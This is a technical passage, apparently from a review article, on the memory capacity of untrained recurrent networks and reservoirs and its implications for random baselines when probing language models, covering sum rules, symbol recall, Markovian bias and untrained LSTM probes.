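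Each end of the range also depends on an assumption about the signal. The paper gives 1 as a lower limit for independent inputs in general, but this cannot be right for Gaussian inputs. If a single unit without feedback is almost always saturated, it holds only the sign of the current input, and a linear readout recovers 2/π, or 64%, of the input's variance. The result for small inputs requires a network without noise, because if the units have noise of a fixed size, a small enough input is lost in it. In simulations of noisy networks, the total capacity for functions of the input was low for weak input weights and rose sharply above a threshold, which falls to zero as the noise does.

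Ballarin and colleagues conclude that total capacity has no practical value as a measure of a network's inherent quality, though they grant that it may give some insight into how a given model handles a given input. Their conclusion holds for published totals that omit the input scale, since these reveal very little about an architecture. A probing experiment, however, fixes both the model and the input, and the memory function then shows what the state holds at each lag for that input. The total is less informative because it is 1 both for a saturated network, which holds only the current input, and for a single linear unit, which can spread its memory over many lags.

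The theorem has a practical consequence for baselines. If training has enlarged a model's input weights or word vectors, a re-initialized copy will operate closer to the linear regime and may remember further back for that reason alone.

### Capacity for all functions of past inputs

When a tanh network loses memory capacity, its N activities usually remain linearly independent functions of the input history. They have stopped being linear functions of it. The information processing capacity accounts for the difference by allowing the readout's target to be any function y of past inputs. If y has mean 0 and variance 1, the capacity for it is

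C[y] = 1 − min_w E[(y(t) − w·x(t))²].

Choosing a past input as y gives the memory function again. Two choices of y are orthogonal if the average of their product is zero, and the capacities for any set of mutually orthogonal choices add up to at most N.

To see why, subtract the mean from each activity and replace the N activities with N uncorrelated combinations of them, u₁ to u_N, each with variance 1. This is possible if the covariance matrix of the state has an inverse, and it makes no difference to what a linear readout can do. The best readout for y gives uᵢ the weight E[uᵢy], so

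C[y] = E[u₁y]² + … + E[u_N y]².

For a fixed uᵢ, the terms E[uᵢy]² are the squares of its coordinates along orthogonal directions, one for each function y. By Pythagoras's theorem, their sum over all y is at most the variance of uᵢ, which is 1. Summing over the N variables uᵢ therefore gives a total of at most N.

The sum equals N if combinations of the functions can approximate any function of the input history (a complete set) and if the state depends only on that history, with the influence of old inputs fading. In a noisy or chaotic network, part of each uᵢ depends on something other than the inputs, so the sum is less than N.

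For inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a standard complete set consists of products of Legendre polynomials, which are mutually orthogonal. The functions of degree 1 are the past inputs themselves, so their capacities add up to the memory capacity. Functions of degree 2 include z(t−1)·z(t−3), and higher degrees involve higher powers or more factors.

A single unit is enough to show the exchange between memory and computation. Suppose that each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that the unit receives the sum of the last three, a + b + c. If the unit is linear, a readout recovers one third of the variance of each input. If the unit saturates fully, its activity is the sign of the sum, which equals

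(a + b + c − abc)/2.

The readout now recovers one quarter of the variance of each input and one quarter of the variance of the product abc. The total is still 1, but a quarter of it now comes from the product, which is a nonlinear function, rather than from memory of the inputs.

The same shift occurs in larger networks. In a simulation with 50 tanh units and a largest singular value of 0.95, raising the input strength moved capacity from degree 1 to degrees 3 and above. The measured total stayed near 50 for weak inputs but fell below 50 for stronger ones, partly because the capacity was spread over many functions. Each function's share was too small to distinguish from finite-sample bias, even after a million steps.

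Tanh units weaken memory because their slopes scale the effect of an old input on the state at every step. Those slopes depend on the other inputs, so the direction in which a given old input moves the state varies with the rest of the history, but a linear readout can use only one fixed direction to recover it. Adding a few linear units to a tanh network can reduce this problem, and doing so improved performance considerably in some simulated tasks.

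Noise makes the trade-off less favourable. It acts like a second input, so a nonlinear network also computes products of signal and noise, which are useless to a readout without access to the noise. The more nonlinear the network, the more capacity it wastes on these products.

### Probes for combinations of inputs

When a linear probe decodes a product of past inputs, the network must have done the multiplication, because the probe can't. But random weights already produce such products, so the result doesn't show that the network learned to compute them. In the three-input example, a probe could predict the sign of abc with 75% accuracy from the activity of one untrained unit, where chance is 50%. The sign of abc gives the parity of the three inputs, which is whether the number of −1s is even or odd. *Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons*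 (Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein, 2010) used parity, a standard test of nonlinear computation, to test random networks with linear classifiers as readouts.

The total capacity of a network with N units is at most N, which limits how well it can recover nonlinear functions of its inputs. The last ten inputs have 10 functions of degree 1, 55 of degree 2 and 220 of degree 3. A network with 100 units that divided its capacity evenly among these 285 functions would recover 35% of the variance of each. Random networks are better at recovering functions of recent inputs and low degree, so they will do better than 35% on some functions and much worse on most. Near-perfect decoding of a particular high-degree function of distant inputs would therefore be hard to attribute to random weights, unless the researcher had picked that function after trying many.

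Symmetry imposes a stricter limit. If tanh units have no bias terms and each input sequence is as likely as its negative, negating the whole history negates the state. A function of even degree doesn't change when the history is negated, so its correlation with every unit is zero. With inputs of +1 and −1, a linear probe of such a network therefore can't detect whether the last two inputs were equal, however many units it uses. A quadratic probe might do so easily. Bias terms or an asymmetric input distribution break the symmetry, and gated networks don't have it.

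The trade-off is another reason a linear probe can miss an old input that the state still holds. In a strongly driven tanh network, that input may appear mainly in products with other inputs.

### Reading more units

The bound also applies to a readout from only L of the N units, with L in place of N. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, studied how memory capacity grows with L. They simulated networks of 1,000 tanh units with Gaussian weights and independent noise of variance 0.01 in each unit, and averaged over ten networks and input sequences. Capacity kept rising with L, but more and more slowly.

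Earlier theories did not capture this because they assumed a readout from a handful of units and ignored the correlations between them. Under these assumptions, each unit contributes the same amount, so the capacity is proportional to L. Haruna and Nakajima point out that in this limit the crude readout behind the harmonic memory is as good as the best one. But the units are slightly correlated because they all receive the same input. The correlations are of order 1/√N, but a readout of about √N units has enough pairs for them to affect the capacity.

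Takasu and Aoyagi derived the capacity for this case as an infinite series. Write m(k) for the share of variance at lag k that a readout recovers from one typical unit. Where the series converges, it adds up to a memory function of

L·m(k) / (1 + L·m(k)).

This is nearly proportional to L when L·m(k) is small. Once it approaches 1, each additional unit adds mostly redundant information.

Each recurrent weight has variance g²/N, where g sets the strength of the weights. For large N, g is approximately the spectral radius. With g = 1.2, an input variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.25, the formula gives a capacity of 0.036 for one unit and 1.32 for 50 units. Proportional growth would give 1.78 for 50 units. Simulations with 10,000 units agreed with the theory until L became too large for the series to converge.

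Stronger inputs, weaker recurrent weights and lower noise all increase the correlations and make the growth level off sooner. Growth is measured relative to the memory of a single unit in the same network, which noise also lowers, so this result doesn't mean that noise helps memory. To test the idea outside the range of the theory, Takasu and Aoyagi drew 100 random combinations of weight strength, input and noise for networks of 1,000 units. The more correlated the units were, the fewer units it took for the capacity to fall to half of what proportional growth would give.

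Takasu and Aoyagi also measured the information processing capacity up to degree 9, using runs of 100,000 steps. In a stable network without noise (g = 0.9), the capacities added up to almost exactly L, so any capacity not used for linear memory went to nonlinear functions. Capacity for degree 3 functions appeared first, followed by higher odd degrees, and each grew superlinearly with L. The same sequence occurred in a chaotic network (g = 2.5) and in a noisy one, although their totals were well below L. Takasu and Aoyagi could not derive this pattern, but they suspect that correlations cause it too.

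A probe that reads a small sample of units from an untrained network should therefore decode mostly single recent inputs. A probe that reads the full state, or a wider network, can also decode combinations of inputs. For a fair baseline, the untrained network must have as many units as the trained model, and the probe must read the same number of units in both.

### The edge of chaos

According to a common rule of thumb, recurrent networks remember best at the edge of chaos. A network is chaotic if small differences between two copies that receive the same input grow instead of dying out, so it lacks the echo state property. Without input, a large Gaussian network becomes chaotic at g = 1. Input raises this threshold because it pushes the units towards the flatter parts of their response curve.

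In *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos*, Haruna and Nakajima (2019) tested the rule for small Gaussian inputs and a readout from a few units. They simulated 1,000 units with a smooth activation function similar to tanh, and derived approximate formulas by treating the units as statistically independent. Chaos begins at g² ≈ 1.39 with an input variance of 0.01, and at g² ≈ 1.64 with a variance of 0.04. The table shows the values their formulas give for the weaker input, per unit read.

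| g² | Lag 0 | Lag 20 | All lags | All lags except 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 1.05 | 0.095 | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1.20 | 0.055 | 0.015 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 1.39 (onset of chaos) | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 2.00 (chaotic) | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Total memory capacity over all lags is close to 1 for weak recurrent weights and declines as they grow, with no peak near the edge of stability. A peak appears only if one excludes lag 0, which needs no recurrence because the current input reaches each unit directly. That peak lies just above g² = 1, where the network would be unstable without input but is stable with it. The best weight strength also depends on the lag. The formulas give about g² = 1.2 for lag 20 and 1.35 for lag 50.

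Takasu and Aoyagi write that the memory of a single unit is greatest near the edge of chaos, but their formula supports this only if lag 0 is left out. With lag 0 included, the total for one unit equals the input variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the variance due to the curvature of the units' response. The variance due to curvature grows with g, so the total falls.

Networks in continuous time have a slightly different optimum. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias, 2016) studies tanh units that each receive their own random input. The readout uses a small fraction of the units to recover the component that all the inputs share, and the rest of the input acts as noise. Small differences can grow in some directions at every moment and still die out in the long run, because the directions of growth change before a difference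 has grown far. The memory due to recurrence peaks in the range where this happens, below the onset of chaos. For delays under about five times the response time of a unit, memory is best near the lower end of the range, and for longer delays near the upper end. The total memory, including each unit's own trace of its input, drops steeply once the network becomes chaotic.

In discrete time, this intermediate range doesn't exist. Haruna and Nakajima attribute the stability of their networks above g² = 1 entirely to the flattening of the response curve. They connect their peak to an earlier analysis of very weak inputs, in which recall quality fell rapidly as g dropped below 1 but only slowly as it rose above 1. Random weights that are slightly too strong should therefore harm the recall of old inputs less than weights that are slightly too weak, at least when the readout uses few units.

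These results don't carry over directly to most probes, which read every unit in a layer. With a full readout and no noise, every network with the echo state property and linearly independent units has the same total capacity, N, over all functions of past inputs. The total therefore stays at N until the onset of chaos, where it begins to fall. Before then, only the split between memory and nonlinear functions changes.

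Being close to the transition between order and chaos matters more when a network's units can take only a few values. Büsing and colleagues compared networks whose units had from two to many possible values, and found the best performance in this transition. With two-valued units, the range of weight strengths that worked well was narrower when each unit received input from more units. With finely graded units, the number of connections made no such difference. The memory capacity of the two-valued networks grew only logarithmically with their size, so doubling the number of units added a roughly constant amount.

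## Random networks fed with symbols

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens aren't quantities, so a network can't take them in as single numbers. The simplest solution is to give each of the D symbols in the vocabulary its own input channel. At every step, the current symbol's channel carries a 1 and all the others carry a 0 (a one-hot vector). The input weights then form a matrix B with one column per symbol, and when symbol i arrives, the network adds column bᵢ to its state. In an untrained network these columns are random and together form a random codebook.

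If the vocabulary is large, a linear readout of a random recurrent network recovers very little of the variance of any channel. The same state may still be enough to identify the symbol the network received 20 steps earlier.

### One budget for all channels

The sum rule for linear networks extends to several inputs. Each combination of lag k and channel i has its own vector Wᵏbᵢ, and if the D channels are independent, the covariance matrix of the state is the sum of the contributions from all these combinations. The trace argument still gives a total of N, but this total now covers all channels as well as all lags, so the memory function of each channel sums to N/D on average.

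One-hot coding of D symbols activates exactly one channel at each step, so the input has only D−1 independent directions. If the symbols are equally frequent, a network of N units has a budget of N/(D−1) lags. Two symbols amount to a single number, so the budget is N lags. A network of 1,000 units has a budget of about one lag with 1,000 symbols and 0.02 lags with 50,000.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, found that a fitted linear readout can use nearly all of the network's memory capacity when the input has few channels. In their simulations, it recovered past vectors of D numbers almost perfectly as long as D times the number of lags stayed below about N, the number of units. With 500 units, it could recover vectors of five numbers from up to about 100 steps back.

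Many language models first convert each token into an embedding, a vector of E numbers, with E far smaller than the vocabulary. A readout from a network of N units can fully reconstruct this vector at up to N/E lags, which is only one lag if the network is as wide as the embedding.

### Naming the symbol

Frady and colleagues also worked out how often a readout can name the right symbol. Their basic network is linear,

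x(t) = a·O·x(t−1) + B·u(t),

where u(t) is the one-hot input, O is a random orthogonal matrix and a is the factor by which the state shrinks at each step. The readout needs no fitting, because it uses the network's own weights. To find the symbol at lag k, it undoes k steps of mixing, compares the result with every vector in the codebook and picks the best match. Picking the highest score is known as a winner-take-all rule.

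Suppose the entries of the codebook are +1 or −1 at random, so that every column has squared length N. The readout gives symbol j the score

hⱼ = bⱼ·O⁻ᵏx(t) / N.

The symbol that entered at lag k has shrunk by a factor of aᵏ, so its own score is aᵏ plus noise. All other symbols score zero plus noise. The noise comes from the rest of the sequence, which is still in the state. After k steps of unmixing, each of those other inputs looks like a random vector unrelated to bⱼ, and an input at lag m adds a^(2m)/N to the variance of the score. Adding up these contributions gives (1 + a² + a⁴ + …)/N = 1/(N(1−a²)). The right score therefore exceeds the others, on average, by

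s(k) = aᵏ·√(N(1−a²))

standard deviations of the noise.

The readout succeeds if the right score beats all D−1 others. When the noise on the right score is h standard deviations, each rival falls below it with probability G(h+s), where G is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over h gives the accuracy

p = ∫ g(h)·[G(h+s)]^(D−1) dh,

where g is the normal density. If s is zero, the integral equals 1/D, which is chance.

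This derivation requires that O preserves lengths, mixes the units well and does not return to its starting point within about N steps, and that there are enough units for the scores to be approximately normal. The distribution of the codebook entries hardly matters. Frady and colleagues got the same accuracy from codebooks of random signs, Gaussian numbers and random phases. Sparse codebooks worked equally well until whole columns became zero.

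The separation s also determines how much variance the scores recover. A channel is active in one step out of D, so its variance is about 1/D. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance is r = s²/D, and the share of variance recovered is r/(1+r). Frady and colleagues derive the same ratio for vectors of D independent numbers.

So a readout needs a separation of s = √D to recover half the variance of a channel. Naming the symbol only requires the correct score to exceed the largest of D−1 noise values, which grows roughly like √(2 ln D). With 1,000 symbols, recovering half the variance takes a separation of about 32, while naming the symbol correctly half the time takes about 3.2. Naming is easier because it uses the fact that exactly one channel was active. Choosing among 1,000 symbols takes only about 10 bits, whereas reconstruction requires a separate estimate for each of the 1,000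 channels.

### A worked example

With 1,000 units, 1,000 equally frequent symbols and a decay of 0.95 per step, the separation at lag 0 is √(1,000 × 0.0975), or 9.87, and it shrinks by 5% with each further lag. Evaluating the integral numerically gives the accuracies below.

| Lag | Separation s | Symbol named correctly | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.87 | >99.9% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 5.91 | 99% | 3.4% |
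| 15 | 4.57 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 3.54 | 61% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 2.74 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 2.12 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 1.27 | 3% | 0.2% |

The readout is right more than half the time up to lag 21, and it should correctly name about 23 of the 50 most recent symbols. Its accuracy at lag 40 is 3%, still well above the chance level of 0.1%.

The shares of variance in the last column add up to 0.95 over all lags, just below the limit of one lag, so a fitted linear readout could recover hardly any more variance than this one does. The readout identifies the current input almost without error even though the share at lag 0 is only 8.9%, so that share alone understates how well the input can be decoded.

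Enlarging the vocabulary only slightly reduces how accurately the readout names symbols. With 50,000 symbols instead of 1,000, it is still correct more than half the time up to lag 16, although the variance recovered at lag 0 drops to about 0.2%. Noise reduces accuracy more. If every unit receives independent noise with the same variance as its input, s falls by a factor of √2, and accuracy at each lag drops to the noiseless accuracy at a lag about seven steps longer.

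Networks without decay do better on short sequences that start from a zero state. The separation is then √(N/M) for every symbol in a sequence of length M. With 1,000 units and 50 symbols, it is 4.5, so the readout identifies each symbol with about 88% accuracy, regardless of its position. This case matters for probes of single sentences, which often reset the network before each sentence. On an endless stream, a network without decay would accumulate noise until no symbol could be recovered.

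### Thirty kinds of network

In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to thirty variants of the echo state network. The variants combine five kinds of dynamics, from plain linear units to leaky tanh units, with two recurrent matrices and three readouts. One matrix is a random permutation, which only moves activities from unit to unit, and the other is a random orthogonal matrix. The readouts are the codebook readout, ridge regression, and a version of the codebook readout that corrects for correlations between units.

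They report that the theory matches experiments throughout, but the information it needs in advance varies. For seven of the 30 variants, it predicts accuracy from the network's design parameters alone. All seven use the codebook readout, and they include tanh units when the recurrent matrix is a permutation. For another 17 variants, the theory needs the averages and covariances of the scores, measured on the running network. The remaining six have no readout to test, because the correlation-corrected readout exists only for linear units. The predictions for the 17 are less impressive than those for the seven, since most of the difficulty in predicting accuracy is in knowing how the scores behave.

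In the seven cases, the predicted curves closely matched simulations with 256 and 1,024 units and alphabets of 4 and 16 symbols. Frady and colleagues had earlier found good agreement over a wide range of alphabet sizes. Both groups used random sequences of equally frequent symbols. In natural text, a probe can also use word frequencies and the links between neighbouring words, so its score may be higher than the theory predicts.

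The single integral above assumes that the scores of different symbols are independent. This works for the codebook readout, but ridge regression produces correlated scores, so the formula overestimates the accuracy of ridge regression. The full theory corrects this by integrating over all D scores.

Kleyko and colleagues also used the theory to predict how many units a network needs to pass a standard test, reproducing a short sequence after a delay. The required number grew exponentially with the delay, and the predictions were close to those found in simulations, though usually a little too low. The exponential growth follows from the formula for s, because with a fixed decay the signal from an old symbol shrinks by a constant factor per step, while the separation grows only with the square root of N.

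Frady and colleagues compared linear networks that forget through decay with networks that forget because their units saturate. After they matched how fast the networks forget, accuracies at each lag were similar but not identical.

### When fitting a readout helps

Most probes learn their weights from recorded states, which is a serious handicap when there are many symbols. Kleyko and colleagues fixed the network at 256 units and trained the regression readout on about 65,000 sequences. It only matched the codebook readout with 64 symbols and did worse with 128, although the codebook readout used no training data. With a vocabulary of thousands, a probe for previous tokens could therefore fail for lack of training data, even if a formula would recover the tokens from the same states.

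Given enough data, regression beats the codebook readout when D times the number of lags is below about N. In that range, regression can remove much of the interference between symbols. The advantage disappears for larger alphabets.

Training the codebook (the input weights) as well as the readout doesn't improve recall of random symbols. Frady and colleagues trained both by backpropagation in a network of 500 linear units with a fixed orthogonal recurrent matrix, and recall was no more accurate than with random input weights and a regression readout. This leaves open whether learned input weights would help with real text, where some symbols matter more than others.

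The codebook readout also resembles a recent account of probes on trained models. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model a network's state as a sum of terms, each binding a content, such as a digit, to a role, such as its position. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols from a vocabulary of 20, then fitted the model to the networks' states. The fitted model accounted for 94% of the variance on average. They used it to construct linear probes for the symbol at each position, and these performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

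A linear random network has this structure before training. Its state is a sum of terms aᵏOᵏbᵢ, where the codebook vector bᵢ represents the symbol and the power k of the recurrent matrix gives its lag. For sequences of fixed length, the lag identifies the position. So being able to build such a probe for a trained recurrent network doesn't show that the network learned to bind symbols to positions.

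### Histories with the same ending

Recall accuracy measures memory at one lag at a time. Another approach is to ask which input histories lead to similar states. In many untrained networks, whether two histories do so depends almost entirely on their most recent symbols.

A network is contracting if every step with the same input brings two states closer together by at least a factor c, where c is below 1. Suppose two sequences have nothing in common except their last n symbols. Before those symbols arrive, their states may be as far apart as the network allows. Each shared symbol then reduces the distance by a factor of c or more, which leaves

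distance ≤ cⁿ × (largest possible distance between two states).

Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, state this bound for any network with contracting updates. The states cluster by the last symbol, each cluster divides into smaller ones by the symbol before it, and so on. This organisation is Markovian because a Markov model also bases its predictions on the most recent symbols.

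Older recurrent networks often used logistic units, whose activities lie between 0 and 1. With N units, no two states are more than √N apart. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so c is at most a quarter of the largest singular value of W. If a network has 16 units and recurrent weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, that singular value is typically about 2.1, so c is at most about 0.53. Two states are then at most about 0.17 apart after five shared symbols and 0.007 after ten.

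A network with small initial weights is therefore approximately a finite-memory machine. After a reset, a network fed only the last L symbols ends up within c^L·√N of the state it would have reached with the full history. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, which extends this work with a fractal analysis of the states, credits Hammer and Tiňo, among others, with showing that one can extract finite-memory machines from such networks before any training.

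The bound also limits linear probes. In the network above, two histories that share their last 10 symbols give states at most 0.007 apart, so a probe needs a weight vector of length at least 140 to make their scores differ by 1. If they share their last 20 symbols, the minimum length is about 80,000. A penalty on large weights will usually rule out weights that large.

Clustering by recent symbols is much weaker when the network forgets slowly. In the linear network of the worked example, the distance between two states shrinks by only 5% with each shared symbol, so after 20 shared symbols it is still 36% of what it was. This slow contraction also keeps older symbols readable.

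### Machines extracted from networks

In the early 1990s, several researchers tried to explain trained recurrent networks by turning them into finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of states, and its current state and the input symbol determine its next state. The researchers ran a network on many sequences, grouped its states into clusters, treated each cluster as one state of the machine, and noted which symbols led from one cluster to another. They used the resulting machine to describe what the network had learned.

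In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1994) argued that such machines can be illusions. His first example is a deterministic network of three tanh units without input, which outputs A if the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started 1,000 copies within 0.01 of one another. After 17 steps, some copies output A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region the network visits. An observer who had grouped the starting states into one cluster would see that cluster lead to different outputs and conclude that the network behaves randomly, and using smaller clusters would only delay this problem.

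His other example shows that the result depends on where the observer draws the boundaries. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is in the left or right half. The record alternates between runs of r and runs of l of nearly equal length. The set of such records for all speeds forms a context-free language, which a finite-state machine can't generate. With three regions instead of two, the same motion produces records that form a context-sensitive language, a still more complex class.

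Kolen's first objection doesn't apply to contracting networks, because their states move closer together under the same input, but his objection about boundaries still applies. The nested clusters of an untrained network make it easy to find a machine that looks meaningful, so finding one after training is little evidence of what training contributed. *Fool's Gold* doesn't test untrained networks, but other work by Kolen found clusters in them, and he argued from this that clusters shouldn't be treated as states the network had discovered.

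### Prediction from untrained states

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how useful the clusters of an untrained network are. They ran a training sequence through a network, sorted its states into up to 300 clusters, and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. They then used these counts to predict the symbols of a new sequence. Unlike the machines that Kolen criticised, this predictor keeps the network running and uses the clusters only to look up probabilities.

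When the network is untrained, its predictor resembles a Markov model whose context varies in length. The clustering algorithm places more clusters in crowded areas of the state space, which correspond to common recent histories, so the predictor distinguishes symbols further back for those histories.

Tiňo and colleagues tested networks with 16 units on two sequences, each using four symbols. One recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, with 8,000 symbols for training and 2,000 for testing. The other was made of strings from an artificial language, where the second half of each string mirrors the first. Every 1 requires a later 3 and every 2 a later 4, in reverse order, as in 1243. Error is the average surprise at the next symbol, scaled so that 0 means perfect prediction and 1 equals guessing among four symbols.

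| Predictor | Laser | Mirrored language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, clusters from an untrained network achieved 97% of the trained network's improvement over guessing. Recent symbols are enough to predict most of that sequence. On the mirrored language, the untrained network achieved only two thirds of the trained network's improvement, because predicting the second half of a string requires the symbols of the first half in reverse order, not just the recent ones. Training brought the error close to the best possible value of 0.477.

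Tiňo and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a trained recurrent network with Markov models and with predictors extracted from the network before training. Judging by the gap between the two tasks, this comparison seems to matter most when recent symbols largely determine the answer, because a good score is then weak evidence of learning.

*Learn more by training less* (Frank, 2006) shows that untrained recurrent weights can even be an advantage. Frank trained networks to predict the next word in an artificial language with up to 42 words. Each training sentence took all its nouns and verbs from one of four groups, while the test sentences mixed the groups. Frank compared fully trained networks with others whose recurrent part was random, linear and untrained. Both kinds passed their states through a small trained hidden layer, so the readout was nonlinear.

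With 20 units and an 18-word vocabulary, the fully trained network processed 62% of the complex test sentences correctly, compared with 28% for the untrained reservoir. But fully trained networks performed best at around 40 units and got worse beyond that, which Frank attributes to overfitting. The reservoirs kept improving with size. With a 42-word vocabulary, the best fully trained network got 84% of complex sentences right, while a reservoir of 100 units got 89% and one of 1,530 units got 93%.

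By the variance budget, a network with 100 units and a 42-word vocabulary has only 2.4 lags' worth of memory. This was evidently enough for sentences of at most six words plus the end marker, because the task requires only choosing plausible next words, not reconstructing the input exactly.

### Present but hard to read

As shown earlier, a single linear unit with a feedback weight of 0.5 and random inputs of +1 or −1 holds its whole input history, although a linear readout recovers only part of it. The arrangement of its states shows why. After a long sequence, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, and the last two inputs determine which quarter of this range it is in.

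| Last input (lag 0) | Input before (lag 1) | State |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 to −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 to 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 to 1 |
| +1 | +1 | 1 to 2 |

Each quarter divides in half according to the input at lag 2, each half divides again according to the input at lag 3, and so on. The nested clusters are now nested intervals, and the state is a kind of binary number with the latest input as its first digit. In double-precision arithmetic, the state can hold roughly the last 50 inputs.

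A linear probe of one unit can only set a threshold. For lag 0, a threshold at zero gives 100% accuracy. For lag 1, the correct answer alternates between −1 and +1 across the four quarters, so no threshold separates the two, and the best thresholds, at −1 or 1, reach 75%. For lag k, the best accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2^(k+1), which is 62.5% at lag 2 and almost chance by lag 10.

Ordinary training wouldn't reach the 75%. Because the inputs are symmetric, logistic regression places its threshold at zero. At lag 1 the probe's output then always matches the last input, which is unrelated to the one before, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. Yet a linear readout recovers 19% of the variance at this lag. The worked example with 1,000 symbols showed the opposite pattern, with nearly perfect naming where little variance was recoverable, so neither measure can replace the other.

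A nonlinear probe's task gets harder as the lag grows, because at lag k it must distinguish 2^(k+1) alternating intervals. A cluster-based method like that of Tiňo and colleagues could assign one cluster to each interval, and 256 clusters would cover the last eight inputs.

A feedback weight below 0.5 gives some protection against noise, because it leaves gaps between the intervals. With a weight of 1/3, two histories that first differ at lag k lead to states at least 1/3ᵏ apart. At lag 10, that minimum is 0.000017, so even slight noise would erase the difference.

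Widening an untrained network can raise a linear probe's score even if the extra units add no information about the input history. Suppose a second unit with no feedback holds only the last input. The first unit's state already determines that input, so the second unit adds no information. But a linear probe can now subtract the second unit's activity from the first's. This leaves half the previous state, whose sign is the input at lag 1, so the probe's best accuracy at that lag rises from 75% to 100%.

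## Untrained LSTMs and the words around a position

Many of the language models that researchers probed in the late 2010s were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what information they keep and discard. Of the early experiments, one in Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) comes closest to measuring memory in the reservoir sense. They tested how well a probe could identify the words around a given word in a sentence from an untrained LSTM's state at that word.

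### Naming the neighbours

Their encoders read each sentence in both directions, with two layers of 500 units per direction, so each layer's state at a word has 1,000 numbers. For the untrained version, they drew all weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the biases to zero. They trained other LSTMs on between 1 million and 63 million sentences to translate English into German, predict the next word (a language model), predict the next sentence (skip-thought) or reproduce the input sentence (an autoencoder).

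The probe took the state at one position as input and predicted the word a fixed number of steps away. In "I love NLP", for example, a probe for the word two steps back should predict "I" from the state at "NLP". The possible outputs were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles. The probe was nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

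The untrained encoders beat every trained one. In both trained and untrained encoders, the first layer was better for a word's immediate neighbours, while the second tended to be better for more distant words. In untrained encoders with up to four layers, Zhang and Bowman found that accuracy peaked sharply at nearby words in the lower layers and was spread more evenly in the upper ones.

### Tagging and the size of the probe's training set

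In the same paper, Zhang and Bowman tested whether probes could identify each word's part of speech, using 45 tags and about 50,000 annotated sentences. They repeated the test with 10% and 1% of the probe's training data. The table shows accuracy in percent. The untrained figures are means over two random draws, and the language model is bidirectional and was trained on 63 million sentences.

| Probe input | All data | 10% | 1% |
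|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag (no network) | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Untrained word vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Untrained LSTM, second layer | 90.4 | 85.0 | 68.8 |
| Language model's word vectors | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Language model, first layer | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained LSTM is about 3 points behind the language model and beats every autoencoder. With 1% of the data, it is 20 points behind and does worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. The result of comparing a trained model with a random baseline can therefore depend heavily on how much data the probe gets.

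Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe recovers the identities of neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorises which combinations go with which tags. Their word-identity test supports the first part of this explanation, since those identities can be decoded from the untrained state. The test also shows that trained encoders preserve word identity less well, so their better tagging can't come from word identity alone.

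With 1% of the data, or at most 500 sentences, a tagging probe on the first layer of the untrained LSTM is 5 points less accurate than one on the LSTM's word vectors, although the layer's state contains the same word plus its context. The neighbouring words enter the untrained state as additional random vectors, which are noise to a probe trained on too few examples to use them. With all the data, the neighbours improve accuracy by almost 4 points. In the trained language model, context adds 6 points with all the data and 5 with 1%, so training puts context into a form that a probe can use with few training examples.

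The probe could do this without memorising whole combinations of words, by learning a separate association for each neighbour, such as that a noun often follows "the", and adding up the evidence. Results from a second task, supertagging, favour this explanation over memorisation of whole combinations. In supertagging, each word gets one of 1,327 labels that describe how it combines with its neighbours. With 1% of the data, the untrained first layer reaches 61.5%, compared with 59.1% for the word vectors. Few exact three-word combinations recur in 500 sentences, but many common neighbours do. Scoring the probe separately on combinations absent from its training data would help settle the question.

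Access to context on both sides of a word can even matter more than training. With all the probe data, the untrained bidirectional LSTM reached 85.4% on supertagging. This was slightly above the 84.9% reached by a language model that was trained on 63 million sentences but read only the words up to the current one.

### What an untrained LSTM should remember

Each LSTM unit has a cell value c, which it carries from step to step, and an output h. Three gates, each between 0 and 1, control them. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value stays, the input gate i how much new material enters, and the output gate o how much of the cell the rest of the network sees. With z(t) for the input vector, and V and U for the input and recurrent weights of the new material,

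c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·tanh(V·z(t) + U·h(t−1)),

h(t) = o·tanh(c(t)).

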